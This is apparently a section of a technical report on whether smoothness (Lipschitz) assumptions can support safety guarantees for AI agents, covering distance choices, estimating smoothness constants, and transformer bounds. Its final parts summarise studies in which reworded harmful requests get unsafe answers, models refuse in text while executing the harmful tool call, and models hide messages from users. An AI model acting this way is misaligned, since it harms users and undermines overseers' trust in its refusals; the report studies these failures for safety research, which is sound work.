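In software, a small change to an input often changes its effect greatly. The commands that delete the folders "./data" and "/data" differ by one character, but the first removes a folder inside the current one, and the second removes a folder at the top level of the disk. If the distance is the number of characters that differ, any two different commands are at least 1 apart, so local generalization holds with L = 1 for any risk function. But the bound limits the harm of a mistake only if ε is below 1, and then only identical commands count as familiar, as with the identity metric.

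Uncertainty can make risk change gradually with the input even when the underlying danger has a sharp edge. Suppose going on is fatal past a certain point, but the agent's only input is a position reading with a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is 0.01. The risk at a given reading is an average over the possible true positions. If all positions were equally likely beforehand, the risk rises by at most about 40 per unit of distance. A sensor ten times as accurate makes this maximum slope ten times as steep, which worsens the theorem's bound even though the better sensor is safer to use.

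Even with the slope, continuing at a reading exactly at the edge is fatal half the time. The slope also exists only if the sensor error is redrawn at every step. If the sensor always reads 0.01 too high, or if the designers don't know where the edge is, the true risk still jumps at the edge, and an agent that keeps making the same mistake there fails every time.

### Assumptions that allow jumps

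A piecewise Lipschitz function changes gradually except at certain breaks, where it may jump. *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (Balcan, Dick and Vitercik, 2017) studies a learner that chooses a setting at each step, such as a parameter of a packing algorithm. A tiny change in the parameter can make the algorithm pick items in a completely different order. In the simplest version, the learner then sees how well every setting would have done at that step.

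No learner can guarantee sublinear regret if the breaks may lie anywhere. Balcan and colleagues therefore assume that the breaks are *dispersed*, meaning that at most k of the T payoff functions have a break in any ball of radius w. A setting within w of the best fixed one then loses at most Lw at each step without a break nearby. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 at each of the other steps, of which there are at most k, so its total loss is at most TLw + k. With a million steps, L = 1, w = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this comes to 2,000. The full regret bound adds a term of order √T, up to logarithms, for finding a good setting.

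This regret is sublinear, but if each lost unit is a catastrophe, it allows thousands of catastrophes. Balcan and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound with the same dependence on k, so better algorithms cannot eliminate the regret caused by the breaks.

Dispersion also requires the breaks to move from one step to the next. For example, if the learner chooses a dose for each new patient, each function breaks at that patient's tolerance. If tolerances vary widely, few functions break in any narrow range of doses. But if all patients have the same tolerance, every function breaks at the same dose, so k equals T and the bound is useless.

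Balcan, Dick and Sharma (2019), in *Learning piecewise Lipschitz functions in changing environments*, allow the best setting to change during the run. With s phases over T steps, discontinuities contribute a term of order sT^(1−β) to the regret bound, where β measures how dispersed the discontinuities are and is typically at least 1/2 in practical problems. For ten phases, a million steps and β = 1/2, sT^(1−β) is 10,000.

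Checking that breaks are dispersed can be the hard part, as *Algorithm Configuration for Structured Pfaffian Settings* (2024) points out, but random variation helps. *Semi-bandit Optimization in the Dispersed Setting* (2019) considers T functions of one variable with at most K breaks each. Suppose that, for any interval of radius ε chosen in advance, the expected number of functions with a break there is at most about Tε. Then the expected number in the worst interval exceeds that bound by at most about √(T log(TK)), or 3,700 for a million functions with one break each. *Sharp Root Anti-Concentration via Projective Incidence and Ordered Root Laws* (2026) relies on the same result.

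*Canopy* (2026) can handle breaks that stay in one place. It sorts the options into a tree of cells and explores more in the cells where it detects a break. If there are K breaks, at most K cells at each level contain one. Its regret is the usual amount for a smooth function plus a penalty that grows with K. But it learns by trying options, so it can't be used when some of them are fatal.

A margin is more useful against irreparable errors. Suppose stopping is always safe, and going on is fatal for inputs of 0.5 or more. If the mentor stops only at those inputs, no finite L satisfies local generalization. If the mentor stops from 0.4 onward, every input where going on is fatal lies at least 0.1 from every input where the mentor goes on, so local generalization holds with L = 10 despite the abrupt change at 0.5.

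The agent does even better than this L suggests, because with any ε below 0.1 it can never copy "go on" across the edge, so it loses nothing. About ten stored answers per action are enough on a line, though ten dimensions would still take on the order of 10 billion. The agent does not need to know where the edge is, because the mentor already stops at 0.4, before the edge at 0.5. As a result, the agent stops unnecessarily between those two points. A margin also requires an action that is safe on both sides of the mentor's switch, and there is no such action in Theorem E.3.

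For some known hazards, a rule works better than any distance. Designers can forbid an agent to delete anything outside one folder. They can also let it copy answers only between inputs that match on every hazard in a list, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. Local generalization then has to hold only within each group of matching inputs, but the agent has to learn about each group separately. Ten yes-or-no attributes that can occur in any combination create 1,024 groups, which raises the number of queries from 2,000 to about 2 million. The rules also don't protect against hazards that nobody listed.

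### Testing a proposed distance

Past data cannot settle which distance is right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the general point with a safety version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. If an AI system has given safe responses throughout training, its record fits the rules "always safe" and "safe until deployment" equally well. Similarly, even if nearby inputs were equally safe in every case tested, safety could still change sharply between nearby inputs that nobody has tested.

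A convincing case for a distance therefore needs a reason to expect no hidden jumps, such as a physical limit on how fast the danger can grow. It also needs tests that the distance could have failed:

- Designers fix the distance and ε in advance, and compute distances without using the mentor's answers to the test inputs. Otherwise the distance may contain the answer, like the extra coordinate above.
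- They collect pairs of inputs that lie within ε of each other but on which the mentor acts differently, since only such pairs can reveal a dangerous jump at that scale. Experts or a simulator then estimate the harm of swapping the two actions.
- They search deliberately for the worst pairs, because a random sample can easily miss a strip 0.001 wide.
- They repeat the test under new conditions, for example with scans from another hospital and another type of scanner.
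- They count how many stored answers the agent needs to cover a realistic stream of inputs. The identity metric would pass every other test on this list.

A sample of a few thousand pairs is sometimes enough. If the agent is expected to make 20 mistakes and the total risk must not exceed 1%, the average mistake may carry a risk of at most 1 in 2,000. If swapping the actions is either harmless or fatal, testing about 6,000 randomly chosen pairs without finding a fatal one would show with 95% confidence that the risk is within this limit. But the pairs must be a fair sample of the mistakes the agent will make after deployment, which designers cannot draw in advance.

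## Whether the smoothness constant can be learned from data

Even with a suitable distance, designers still need a value for the smoothness constant L. SafeOpt and LoSBO subtract L times the distance before they certify an untried option, so they need L before they explore. But L depends on the steepest part of the safety function, which may be somewhere the agent has not been and is not allowed to go until it has L. Fiedler and colleagues therefore consider the existing methods of estimating L unsuitable for tasks where every violation matters.

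Data from safe places can also lead to a severe underestimate of the smoothness constant. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. The final size changes by at most about 4.5 per unit of a for values of a up to 0.9999, but by about 2.2 billion per unit at 1.0001.

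### Why readings give only a lower bound

Suppose designers measure the risk without error at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and every reading is zero. A risk of zero everywhere fits these readings, with L = 0. So does a risk that climbs from 0 at 0.3 to 0.5 at 0.35 and falls back to 0 at 0.4, with L = 10. Between any two readings, the risk must somewhere be at least as steep as the straight line that joins them, so the steepest such line gives a lower bound on L, but the readings give no upper bound.

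Denser readings don't change this. With 1,001 readings, a spike of height 0.5 still fits between two neighboring readings if its slope is 1,000. Readings alone can't establish a bound on L, but if the designers already know that L is at most 2, the original eleven readings prove that the risk never exceeds 0.1.

Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, makes the same point for noisy simulations: nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every point. Keslin instead constructs a lower confidence bound, the smallest L for which some function fits the noisy averages acceptably well, and proves that it converges to the true L as the number of random sample points grows. With a laxer confidence level, this bound exceeds the true L more often, so Keslin says it could "in some sense" serve as an upper bound. This is little help for safety,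 because even at the laxest level the bound is only the steepest slope between the noisy averages. If all eleven averages are near zero, it can be small even when the function has the spike.

The RKHS norm has the same problem. Many functions in a kernel's space pass through a given set of exact readings, and software can compute the smoothest of them, meaning the one with the smallest norm. The true function also passes through the readings, so its norm cannot be smaller. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the relation

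‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²,

where f is the true function and s is the smoothest fit. The readings determine ‖s‖ but not ‖f − s‖. For the eleven zeros, s is zero everywhere and so is its norm. The spike has a norm of about 2.2 under the Laplace kernel with a length scale of 1.

### What estimators add

To get more than a lower bound, an estimator has to assume something about what happens between the readings.

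*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) estimates the Lipschitz constant by choosing from an increasing list of candidates, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The method measures the function at uniformly random points and picks the smallest candidate that is at least as large as the slope between every pair of measurements. If the true constant is 5, the estimate rises to 8 once some pair has a slope above 4, and it is valid from then on. For any Lipschitz function, the estimate becomes valid after finitely many steps, but the number of steps depends on the unknown function, so nobody can tell whether the current estimate is valid. The method is also as likely to sample a point in an unsafe region as in a safe region of the same size.

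*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) shows, under a further assumption it calls mild, that with m uniform random samples in n dimensions, the chance that no pair of samples gives an estimate within τ of the true constant is at most 3 exp(−mκτ^(2n−1)), where κ depends on n. Halving the tolerance τ at the same confidence takes twice as many samples in one dimension and about 524,000 times as many in ten.

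Better algorithms can't entirely remove this need for samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves lower limits on the number of samples required, with and without noise. The paper's least-squares method converges to the true L as the amount of data grows without limit, and it runs faster than earlier methods with that property. The task is hard because a steeper slope can hide in many places. If the slope can change by at most M per unit of distance, a bump that hides an extra slope of τ needs a radius of about τ/M. Roughly (M/τ)^n such bumps fit side by side in n dimensions, and the designers have to check each place. With M = 4 and τ = 0.1, that is roughly 40 places in one dimension and 10^16 in ten.

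A bound M on the second derivative would also solve the problem of the eleven zeros. Between readings 0.1 apart, the slope can exceed that of the line joining them by at most 0.05 × M. The joining lines here have slope 0, so if M is 4, L is at most 0.2. But designers would then have to know M, and the readings give only a lower bound on it, as they do for L.

*An assumed distribution over functions.* *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) derives a Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability if the function is a random draw from a known Gaussian process. With the squared-exponential kernel, for example, a draw's slope at any point has a standard deviation of 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the length scale. If the designers assume a length scale of 1 and the right one is 0.1, typical slopes are ten times as steep as they expect. Fiedler and colleagues also object that a real system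 is one fixed function, so a guarantee about random draws may not apply to it.

The smoothness constant L can be estimated from similar earlier tasks. *Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity* (2021) describes a learner that records the steepest slope in each earlier task, takes one of the highest, and adds a margin. It chooses a high value because too low an L can lead to almost linear regret. This is reasonable for a machine when there is data from many others of the same model, but a new kind of machine has no such history.

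Wenzel and colleagues estimate a function's norm by extrapolation. They measure the function on ever denser grids and compute the norm of the smoothest fit each time. This norm rises toward the true one, and they prove that, for certain kernels, the function's smoothness determines how fast the gap closes. They can therefore fit a curve to the values and estimate where it will level off. A more cautious version aims for an upper bound. For x² under one kernel, it gave 1.59188, just above the true norm of 1.59164.

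Wenzel and colleagues state that the cautious version always gave an upper bound, but their table of results contains an exception. For a sine wave under the same kernel, the estimate was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. A small margin would cover the difference. A spike that falls between all the grid points is a more serious problem, because the fit is zero on every grid and the extrapolated estimate is therefore also zero. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is exact only in the limit and that applying it to finitely many points is partly heuristic. The method also requires safe, noise-free evaluations of the function on a dense grid, which restricts it to a few dimensions.

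Designers could use the average slope instead of the worst-case constant L. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. A function on [0, 1] that is flat except for one spike of height 0.5 has an average absolute slope of 1, however narrow the spike. The average is useful for prediction, where errors in a thin strip matter little, but an agent cannot use it to determine how far it can safely step.

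### PACSBO and its successor

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, replace SafeOpt's fixed norm bound with an estimate that the algorithm updates as it explores.

1. A small neural network guesses the norm from two things: the norm of the fitted curve so far, and how densely the agent has measured. The designers train it on artificial functions whose norms they know.
2. The algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the readings, up to noise. Each is a sum of kernel bumps. The readings fix the weights of the bumps at the measured points, and the other bumps get random positions and random weights within a range that the designers choose.
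3. It averages the norms of these functions and adds a margin, because it has drawn only finitely many.
4. If the network's guess is at least this high, the algorithm uses it. If not, it draws more functions, and eventually multiplies the guess by a safety factor.

The theorem guarantees that a guess that passes this check is at least the true norm, with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the true norm is no higher than the average over infinitely many such random functions. The δ therefore covers only the sampling error from step 2. With unlimited computing power, this error would disappear and the theorem would reduce to its assumption.

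The estimates improve with data. In examples where the true norm was 1, the lowest value that passed the check was 5.71 after five readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. But with few readings, the estimates depend mostly on the designers' choices. Each random function had 100 bumps with weights between −1 and 1, which gives a typical norm of about 5.8 before any readings. If all the readings are zero, doubling the range of the weights doubles the norm of every random function, and so doubles the result of the check.

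In the experiments, PACSBO explored more of a function with norm 2 than SafeOpt did when given a norm bound of 10. When the experimenters made both algorithms assume the function was smoother than it was, SafeOpt tried unsafe options and PACSBO did not. The theorem does not explain this second result, because its assumption probably failed there and PACSBO's safety came from the neural network's guess. PACSBO also tuned a controller for balancing a real pendulum upright, with no failures in 15 samples.

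The 2025 successor makes the theorem independent of the neural network. It draws 1,000 random functions through the readings, discards those with the highest norms (up to about 78 at the paper's settings) and uses the highest remaining norm as its estimate. The proof assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones. If so, the true norm is one more draw and should rarely land among the highest 8%. With 99% confidence over the sample of random functions, the estimate is at least as high as the true norm with probability at least 90%.

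Tokmak and colleagues also prove that the whole algorithm is safe, which the 2024 paper did not. The algorithm needs no separate L, because a norm bound already limits how fast the function can change, measured in the kernel's own distance. With their settings, the theorem guarantees a run without violations with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. That leaves up to an 11% chance of an unsafe experiment, which is far too high if the first one is fatal. The designers could lower the 10% share of this risk to 0.1% by drawing about 6,600 random functions, without measuring the real system again. Because this hundredfold reduction would require no new evidence, the guarantee gets most of its strength from the assumption.

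One step of the proof also looks doubtful. The algorithm keeps the lowest estimate so far to cover all iterations at once, and the proof assumes this minimum is no more likely to be too low than a single estimate. But the minimum is too low whenever any of the estimates is. If 50 independent estimates each had a 10% chance of being too low, the minimum would be too low in 99.5% of runs. Estimates from overlapping data are far from independent, so the real figure should be much lower, but the stated 10% does not follow.

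The problem did not show up in the paper's own test, where the algorithm underestimated the norm for only two of 200 functions. But the experimenters built those functions much as the algorithm builds its random ones, so the central assumption was nearly true by construction. On a toy function with norm 5, the successor stayed safe and found the best option, while SafeOpt made unsafe choices when given a bound of 1 and missed the best option when given a bound of 25. After the experimenters changed the conditions in six simulated tasks, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing, the successor improved the trained policies in all six without a violation. It then did the same for a real pendulum over 30 iterations.

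Tokmak and colleagues concede that their method is essentially Bayesian and that nobody can sample from nature's distribution of functions, which is the method's main weakness. They reply that SafeOpt's fixed bound is also prior knowledge, and a cruder kind because data cannot correct it. This is a fair defense if the alternative is SafeOpt with a guessed norm. But like the Bayesian agents in the earlier section, the method loses its guarantees if the prior leaves out the dangerous case.

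### Which constant an engineer can know

Fiedler and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. They argue that users cannot even tell what a cautious guess for the norm would be, so LoSBO's safety depends only on L and a limit on measurement error.

PACSBO answers that L and the error limit are usually unknown too, and in 2025 Tokmak and coauthors described estimating L as about as hard as estimating the norm. Recent papers are divided. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes a known L, arguing that L can be more intuitive to estimate from data. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes a known norm. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) finds norm-based bounds often too conservative but notes that finding an upper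 bound on L "is not trivial" either. Tokmak and Fiedler, who had taken opposite sides, then wrote the 2026 paper on extrapolation with Wenzel.

Which side is right depends on where the constant comes from. If it has to come from readings, L has no advantage, because the spike makes both estimates wrong. If it can come from a known mechanism, as with the formula for a car's stopping distance, L is much easier to defend. But even a correct L can be too large to be useful. For the system that multiplies its state by *a*, an engineer can calculate that L is 2.2 billion for values of *a* up to 1.0001. With a safety margin of 1, an agent could then change *a* by less than a billionth at a time.

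### Algorithms that never use L

Another reply is that some agents, such as Plaut and colleagues' mentored agent, do not take the smoothness constant L as an input. This is an advantage over SafeOpt and LoSBO, where setting L too low can lead to too much risk.

However, L still determines how dangerous the agent is. In the earlier example with 1,024 thresholds and a million steps, the bound was about 0.32 × L expected catastrophes. If L is 0.01, the risk is at most about 0.3%. If L is 10, the bound is 3.2 expected catastrophes, which rules out almost nothing. The agent runs the same code in both cases, and its designers cannot tell from the theorem which one applies.

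For any fixed L, the excess risk still goes to zero as the horizon grows, but without knowing L, we cannot use the theorem to calculate how long the horizon must be. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if L is ten times as high as expected, the agent needs a horizon 10,000 times as long for the same bound in one dimension and 10^22 times as long in ten dimensions. The agent cannot discover this error itself, because it never sees the payoffs.

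The theorem shows that asking about unfamiliar inputs is a sound strategy in the long run, which supports the design of the agent. Without a value for L, however, it does not support a decision to deploy the agent, because an operator deciding whether a particular agent may fly a particular aircraft for a year needs a numerical bound on the risk.

### Partial ways out

In a simulator, unsafe options harm nobody, so designers can measure slopes everywhere, including outside the safe region. Similarly, in their main application, Wenzel and colleagues estimated the norm of a chemical reactor's controller, whose output they could compute for any input without running the reactor. The resulting error bound held at every point they checked on a 100-by-100 grid.

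A smoothness constant L measured in a simulator may not hold in reality, because even small errors in the simulator's values can hide steep slopes. Designers can work around this if they know that the simulated safety value is never off by more than e. Moving a distance d from an option can then lower the real safety value by at most L × d + 2e, where L is the simulator's constant. If L is 1 and e is 0.05, an option with a real safety value of 1 certifies everything within a distance of 0.9. However, the designers have to know e, including in places where they have never compared the simulator with reality.

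A near miss, meaning a reading close to the safety limit, gives some information about how steep the function is near that limit. More generally, if two readings differ by more than L times the distance between the points where they were taken, plus twice the largest measurement error, then the assumed L is too small and the agent should stop. Every agent that relies on L should run this check, since it needs no extra readings. But the check can't confirm that L is large enough, and the reading that fails it may itself be the catastrophe.

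Designers can deliberately set L high by multiplying their best estimate by a safety factor. In the earlier SafeOpt example, the true safety value is 1 − x and the agent measures without error at the edge of the region it has certified. Certifying 99% of the safe range takes 7 measurements with L = 2, 90 with L = 20, and 919 with L = 200. A high bound is therefore practical in one dimension if measurements are exact and easy to make.

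Overestimating can do much more harm in other settings. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) reports a 25-dimensional problem in which the certified region never reached the edge of the safe region because the estimate of L was too high. Overestimating the norm can be worse. In an example from the 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues, SafeOpt could not certify any option when the guess was five times the true norm. A safety factor of ten, or even a thousand, also doesn't help if the slope jumps from 4.5 to 2.2 billion just past the edge.

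### Validating a constant

A long record without violations is weak evidence for a proposed value of L, even if it includes held-out readings, because an agent that stays in a flat region will have such a record whatever the slope is elsewhere. A convincing case for L, like one for a proposed distance, needs a physical mechanism and a value fixed before the tests. The designers would then search for the steepest slope between two points, mainly beyond the safety limit, using a simulator or expendable equipment.

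The designers should also state how narrow a dangerous region their tests could have missed. About 3,000 random readings have a 95% chance of hitting a dangerous strip that covers 0.1% of the range. In ten dimensions, a dangerous cube with sides a tenth as long as the range fills one ten-billionth of the space, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 30 billion readings. Only the argument from the mechanism offers any protection against regions too small for the tests to find reliably.

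Automatic estimators such as PACSBO need to be tested on functions that their developers did not generate. Researchers could collect real systems whose safety values they can map completely afterwards, run the estimator on the early, safe readings from each, and count how often its estimate was too low. Two failures in 200 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the estimator would have to succeed on about 3,000 systems in a row, and those systems would have to resemble the one the designers want to protect.

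## Whether the risk of neural-network agents varies smoothly

An engineer who derives L from a car's stopping distance knows how the danger of a given action changes from one situation to the next. If a neural network chooses the action, a tiny change in the input may also change which action it chooses. Whether a guarantee tolerates such jumps depends on what its theorem assumes to be smooth.

### The world, the mentor's advice and the network

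Suppose a network should brake for every obstacle closer than 12 meters, and it does, except when the obstacle is between 5.29 and 5.31 meters away. Three things could vary smoothly in this example, and only the last one jumps.

- *The risk of a fixed action.* Driving on is about as dangerous at 5.3 meters as at 5.2.
- *The transfer of the mentor's action.* The mentor brakes at both distances, so copying the action from one to the other is safe, and local generalization holds.
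- *The network's own behavior.* The network brakes at 5.2 meters and drives on at 5.3.

The glitch does not harm Plaut and colleagues' mentored agent, even if this network is its default learner. When the network proposes driving on at 5.3 meters, the agent looks for a nearby input where the mentor drove on, finds none, and asks the mentor. Their theorem requires local generalization, which designers would usually derive from the smoothness of each action's risk. The theorem covers a jump in the network's output in the same way as any other wrong proposal.

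Liaw and Plaut's agent has no such check, and their theorem assumes that the reward for committing to its policy is Lipschitz with constant L. If the policy is this network, the agent would commit at 5.3 meters because of good results at 5.2 and 5.4, and the car would crash.

The reward for committing depends on both the world and the network. Suppose that, per unit of distance, the reward of each fixed action changes by at most W and at most a share K of the network's probability shifts between actions. If the best and worst actions at any input differ in reward by at most S, then L is at most W + S × K. With W = 0.02 and S = 10, this bound is 1.02 when K = 0.1 and about 1,000 when K = 100. Liaw and Plaut put no lower limit on rewards, so S may be infinite, in which case even a very smooth network doesn't guarantee a finite L.

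A smooth network is not strictly necessary either. A car may pass an obstacle on the left for one input and on the right for a nearby one, and if both are equally safe, the reward doesn't jump. But an operator who deploys a finished language model without a mentor is in the situation Liaw and Plaut consider, and has to know something about how the network behaves between tested inputs.

### Multiplying the layers

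A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the standard way to bound its Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer's constant and multiply the bounds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps.

1. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Its constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, known as the spectral norm.
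2. Between linear layers, the network applies a simple function to each number. The most common one replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1.
3. If one layer can double a difference and the next can triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. The constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the layers' constants.

If each of ten layers has a Lipschitz constant of 3, multiplying the constants gives a bound of 59,049 for the network. The true constant may be much smaller, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. For example, suppose one layer triples horizontal differences and divides vertical ones by three, and the next does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 9.

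A smaller bound on the Lipschitz constant allows a guarantee to cover larger changes to the input. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. Even if the scores are Lipschitz, the answer is not, because it jumps wherever the top two scores cross. If the highest score leads by a margin M and the scores have constant L, Brau and colleagues show that no change to the input smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the answer. With a margin of 1, this limit is 0.71 for L = 1 and 0.000012 for L = 59,049.

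Training can greatly lower the bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two small image classifiers, each with about 45% accuracy. One had a bound of 7,618.8, while the other, whose matrices they capped during training, had a bound of 15.2. The capped network also lost less accuracy when they perturbed the images.

### Why attention has no finite constant

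Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention layers, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. For each token, the layer computes a score with every token in the sequence, turns the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average. It computes the scores by multiplying the tokens' numbers together, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

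Self-attention can turn a small change in input into a much larger change in output. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and the score of two tokens is their product. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it weights all three equally and its output is 0. If it moves to 0.01, it gives more weight to 10 and its output rises to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in input. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the slope at zero is about 6,700. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) uses this effect to prove that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded.

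The lack of smoothness comes from multiplying tokens together, not from softmax, the step that converts scores into weights. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, and measures values as high as 0.4999 in the language model GPT-2.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) replies that real inputs come from a finite set, so they are bounded, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set. This is correct but doesn't help much, because every function on a finite list of distinct inputs has a finite constant, including one that becomes fatal at a single input. An operator needs a small constant, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the bound for attention grows with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

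### Networks with enforced constants

Newhouse and colleagues tried to build transformers with a small Lipschitz constant from the start. They capped how far each matrix could stretch a vector and rescaled the attention scores. They also replaced the usual sum of each layer's input and output with a weighted average. With the sum, even a layer with constant 1 can double the difference between two inputs, and 100 such layers can multiply it by about 10^30. The weighted average avoids this doubling as long as the layer's own constant is at most 1.

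This worked well for a transformer with 2 million parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on Shakespeare's plays. With a bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy at predicting the text and had a lower prediction error than a published baseline, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The trade-off between the bound and performance was much worse with 145 million parameters and internet text.

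| Upper bound on the constant | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

The bound guarantees that the third network's output changes by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10^−264. The true Lipschitz constant is probably far lower than the bound, because the network was operating far from its worst case when tested on a batch of 393,000 tokens. The largest number inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This measurement does not establish a tighter bound.

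Such a bound would make Liaw and Plaut's algorithm reckless, because a higher L makes their agent slower to rule out a harmful bin, whereas it makes SafeOpt more cautious. With one-dimensional bins 0.01 wide, the average loss has to exceed 0.01 before the agent rules out a bin if L is 1, and 10 if L is 1,000. With an L of 10^264, the agent would never stop committing.

Image networks without attention have done better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no change within a given radius alters the answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best network for a radius of 36/255 classified 57.0% of images correctly, with a certified accuracy of 41.2%. For a radius of 1, the figures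 were 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with a certified accuracy of 14.2% for the best earlier network in their comparison. Accuracy kept rising as they widened the networks, but adding layers beyond 64 didn't help.

Even the larger radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 covers switching one color of one pixel fully on, or changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by less than one step on the usual 256-step scale. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. They also stress that a certificate shows that a network's output is stable, not that it is correct. A network that is confidently wrong about an obstacle stays wrong throughout the certified radius.

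### What tests of language models have found

Without a useful proof, researchers can measure how much a network's behavior changes when they alter its input slightly. Because such tests measure only the network's behavior, they provide little evidence about whether a mentor's action would be safe in a neighboring situation.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the same 370 harmful requests in five forms, the original and four rewordings or translations with the same meaning. The share of unsafe answers, averaged across the models, varied little between forms, from 8% to 13%. But answers to individual requests were much less stable. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

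Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case. It answered 14.9% of the original requests unsafely, and the rate was lower in each of the other four forms, from 6.5% to 14.3%. But different requests failed in different forms, so 27.8% got an unsafe answer in at least one. Randomness doesn't seem to explain this, because the safety label never changed when Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times for two of the models. Rewording also turned 6% to 18% of a separate set of harmless requests from answered to refused.

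Whether this violates smoothness depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the number of changed letters, a translation is far from the original. If distance is the difference in meaning, the two are very close, and a jump in risk between them implies a very large L.

Models can also change their answers to ordinary questions when the wording changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. They found that paraphrasing a question often turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although models usually answered at least one version correctly. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70% to 85% of questions.

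In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. They reworded each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In a customer-service simulation, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks that involve browsing the web, several models did markedly worse. Changes of format, such as new field names or date styles, mostly had little effect on either set of tasks.

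These scores probably make the agents look smoother than they are. The robustness score divides average accuracy after rewording by average accuracy before. If rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the score is still 1.

The largest jumps in risk appear when a model can act through tool calls as well as write text. Tool calls are structured requests to other software, such as an email program or a database. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found cases in all of them where the text refused a harmful request while the tool call carried it out. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that models made the unsafe call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

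According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the shift in refusals is already present when a tool is merely available. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that describing the same tools in a structured format instead of plain text weakens the internal signal associated with refusing. A record of safe chat is therefore poor evidence that the model will be safe when it has tools, however similar the requests are.

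### The case for smoothness

The same studies also found evidence of stability. Rewording barely changed average rates, and most agents handled format changes well. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness, calibration and compliance with safety rules generally improve with model size, and that the latest models are modestly less sensitive to wording. However, larger models were often less consistent from run to run, possibly because they have more ways to solve a task.

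Behavior also responds to features of a scenario that ought to matter. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. They recorded how often a model did something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message. The largest effects came from stated goals, conflicts between the model's goal and people's, explicit warnings against misbehavior, and instructions about acting independently. They also varied the date in the scenario and the names of formatting tags, but the effects of these were not among the largest.

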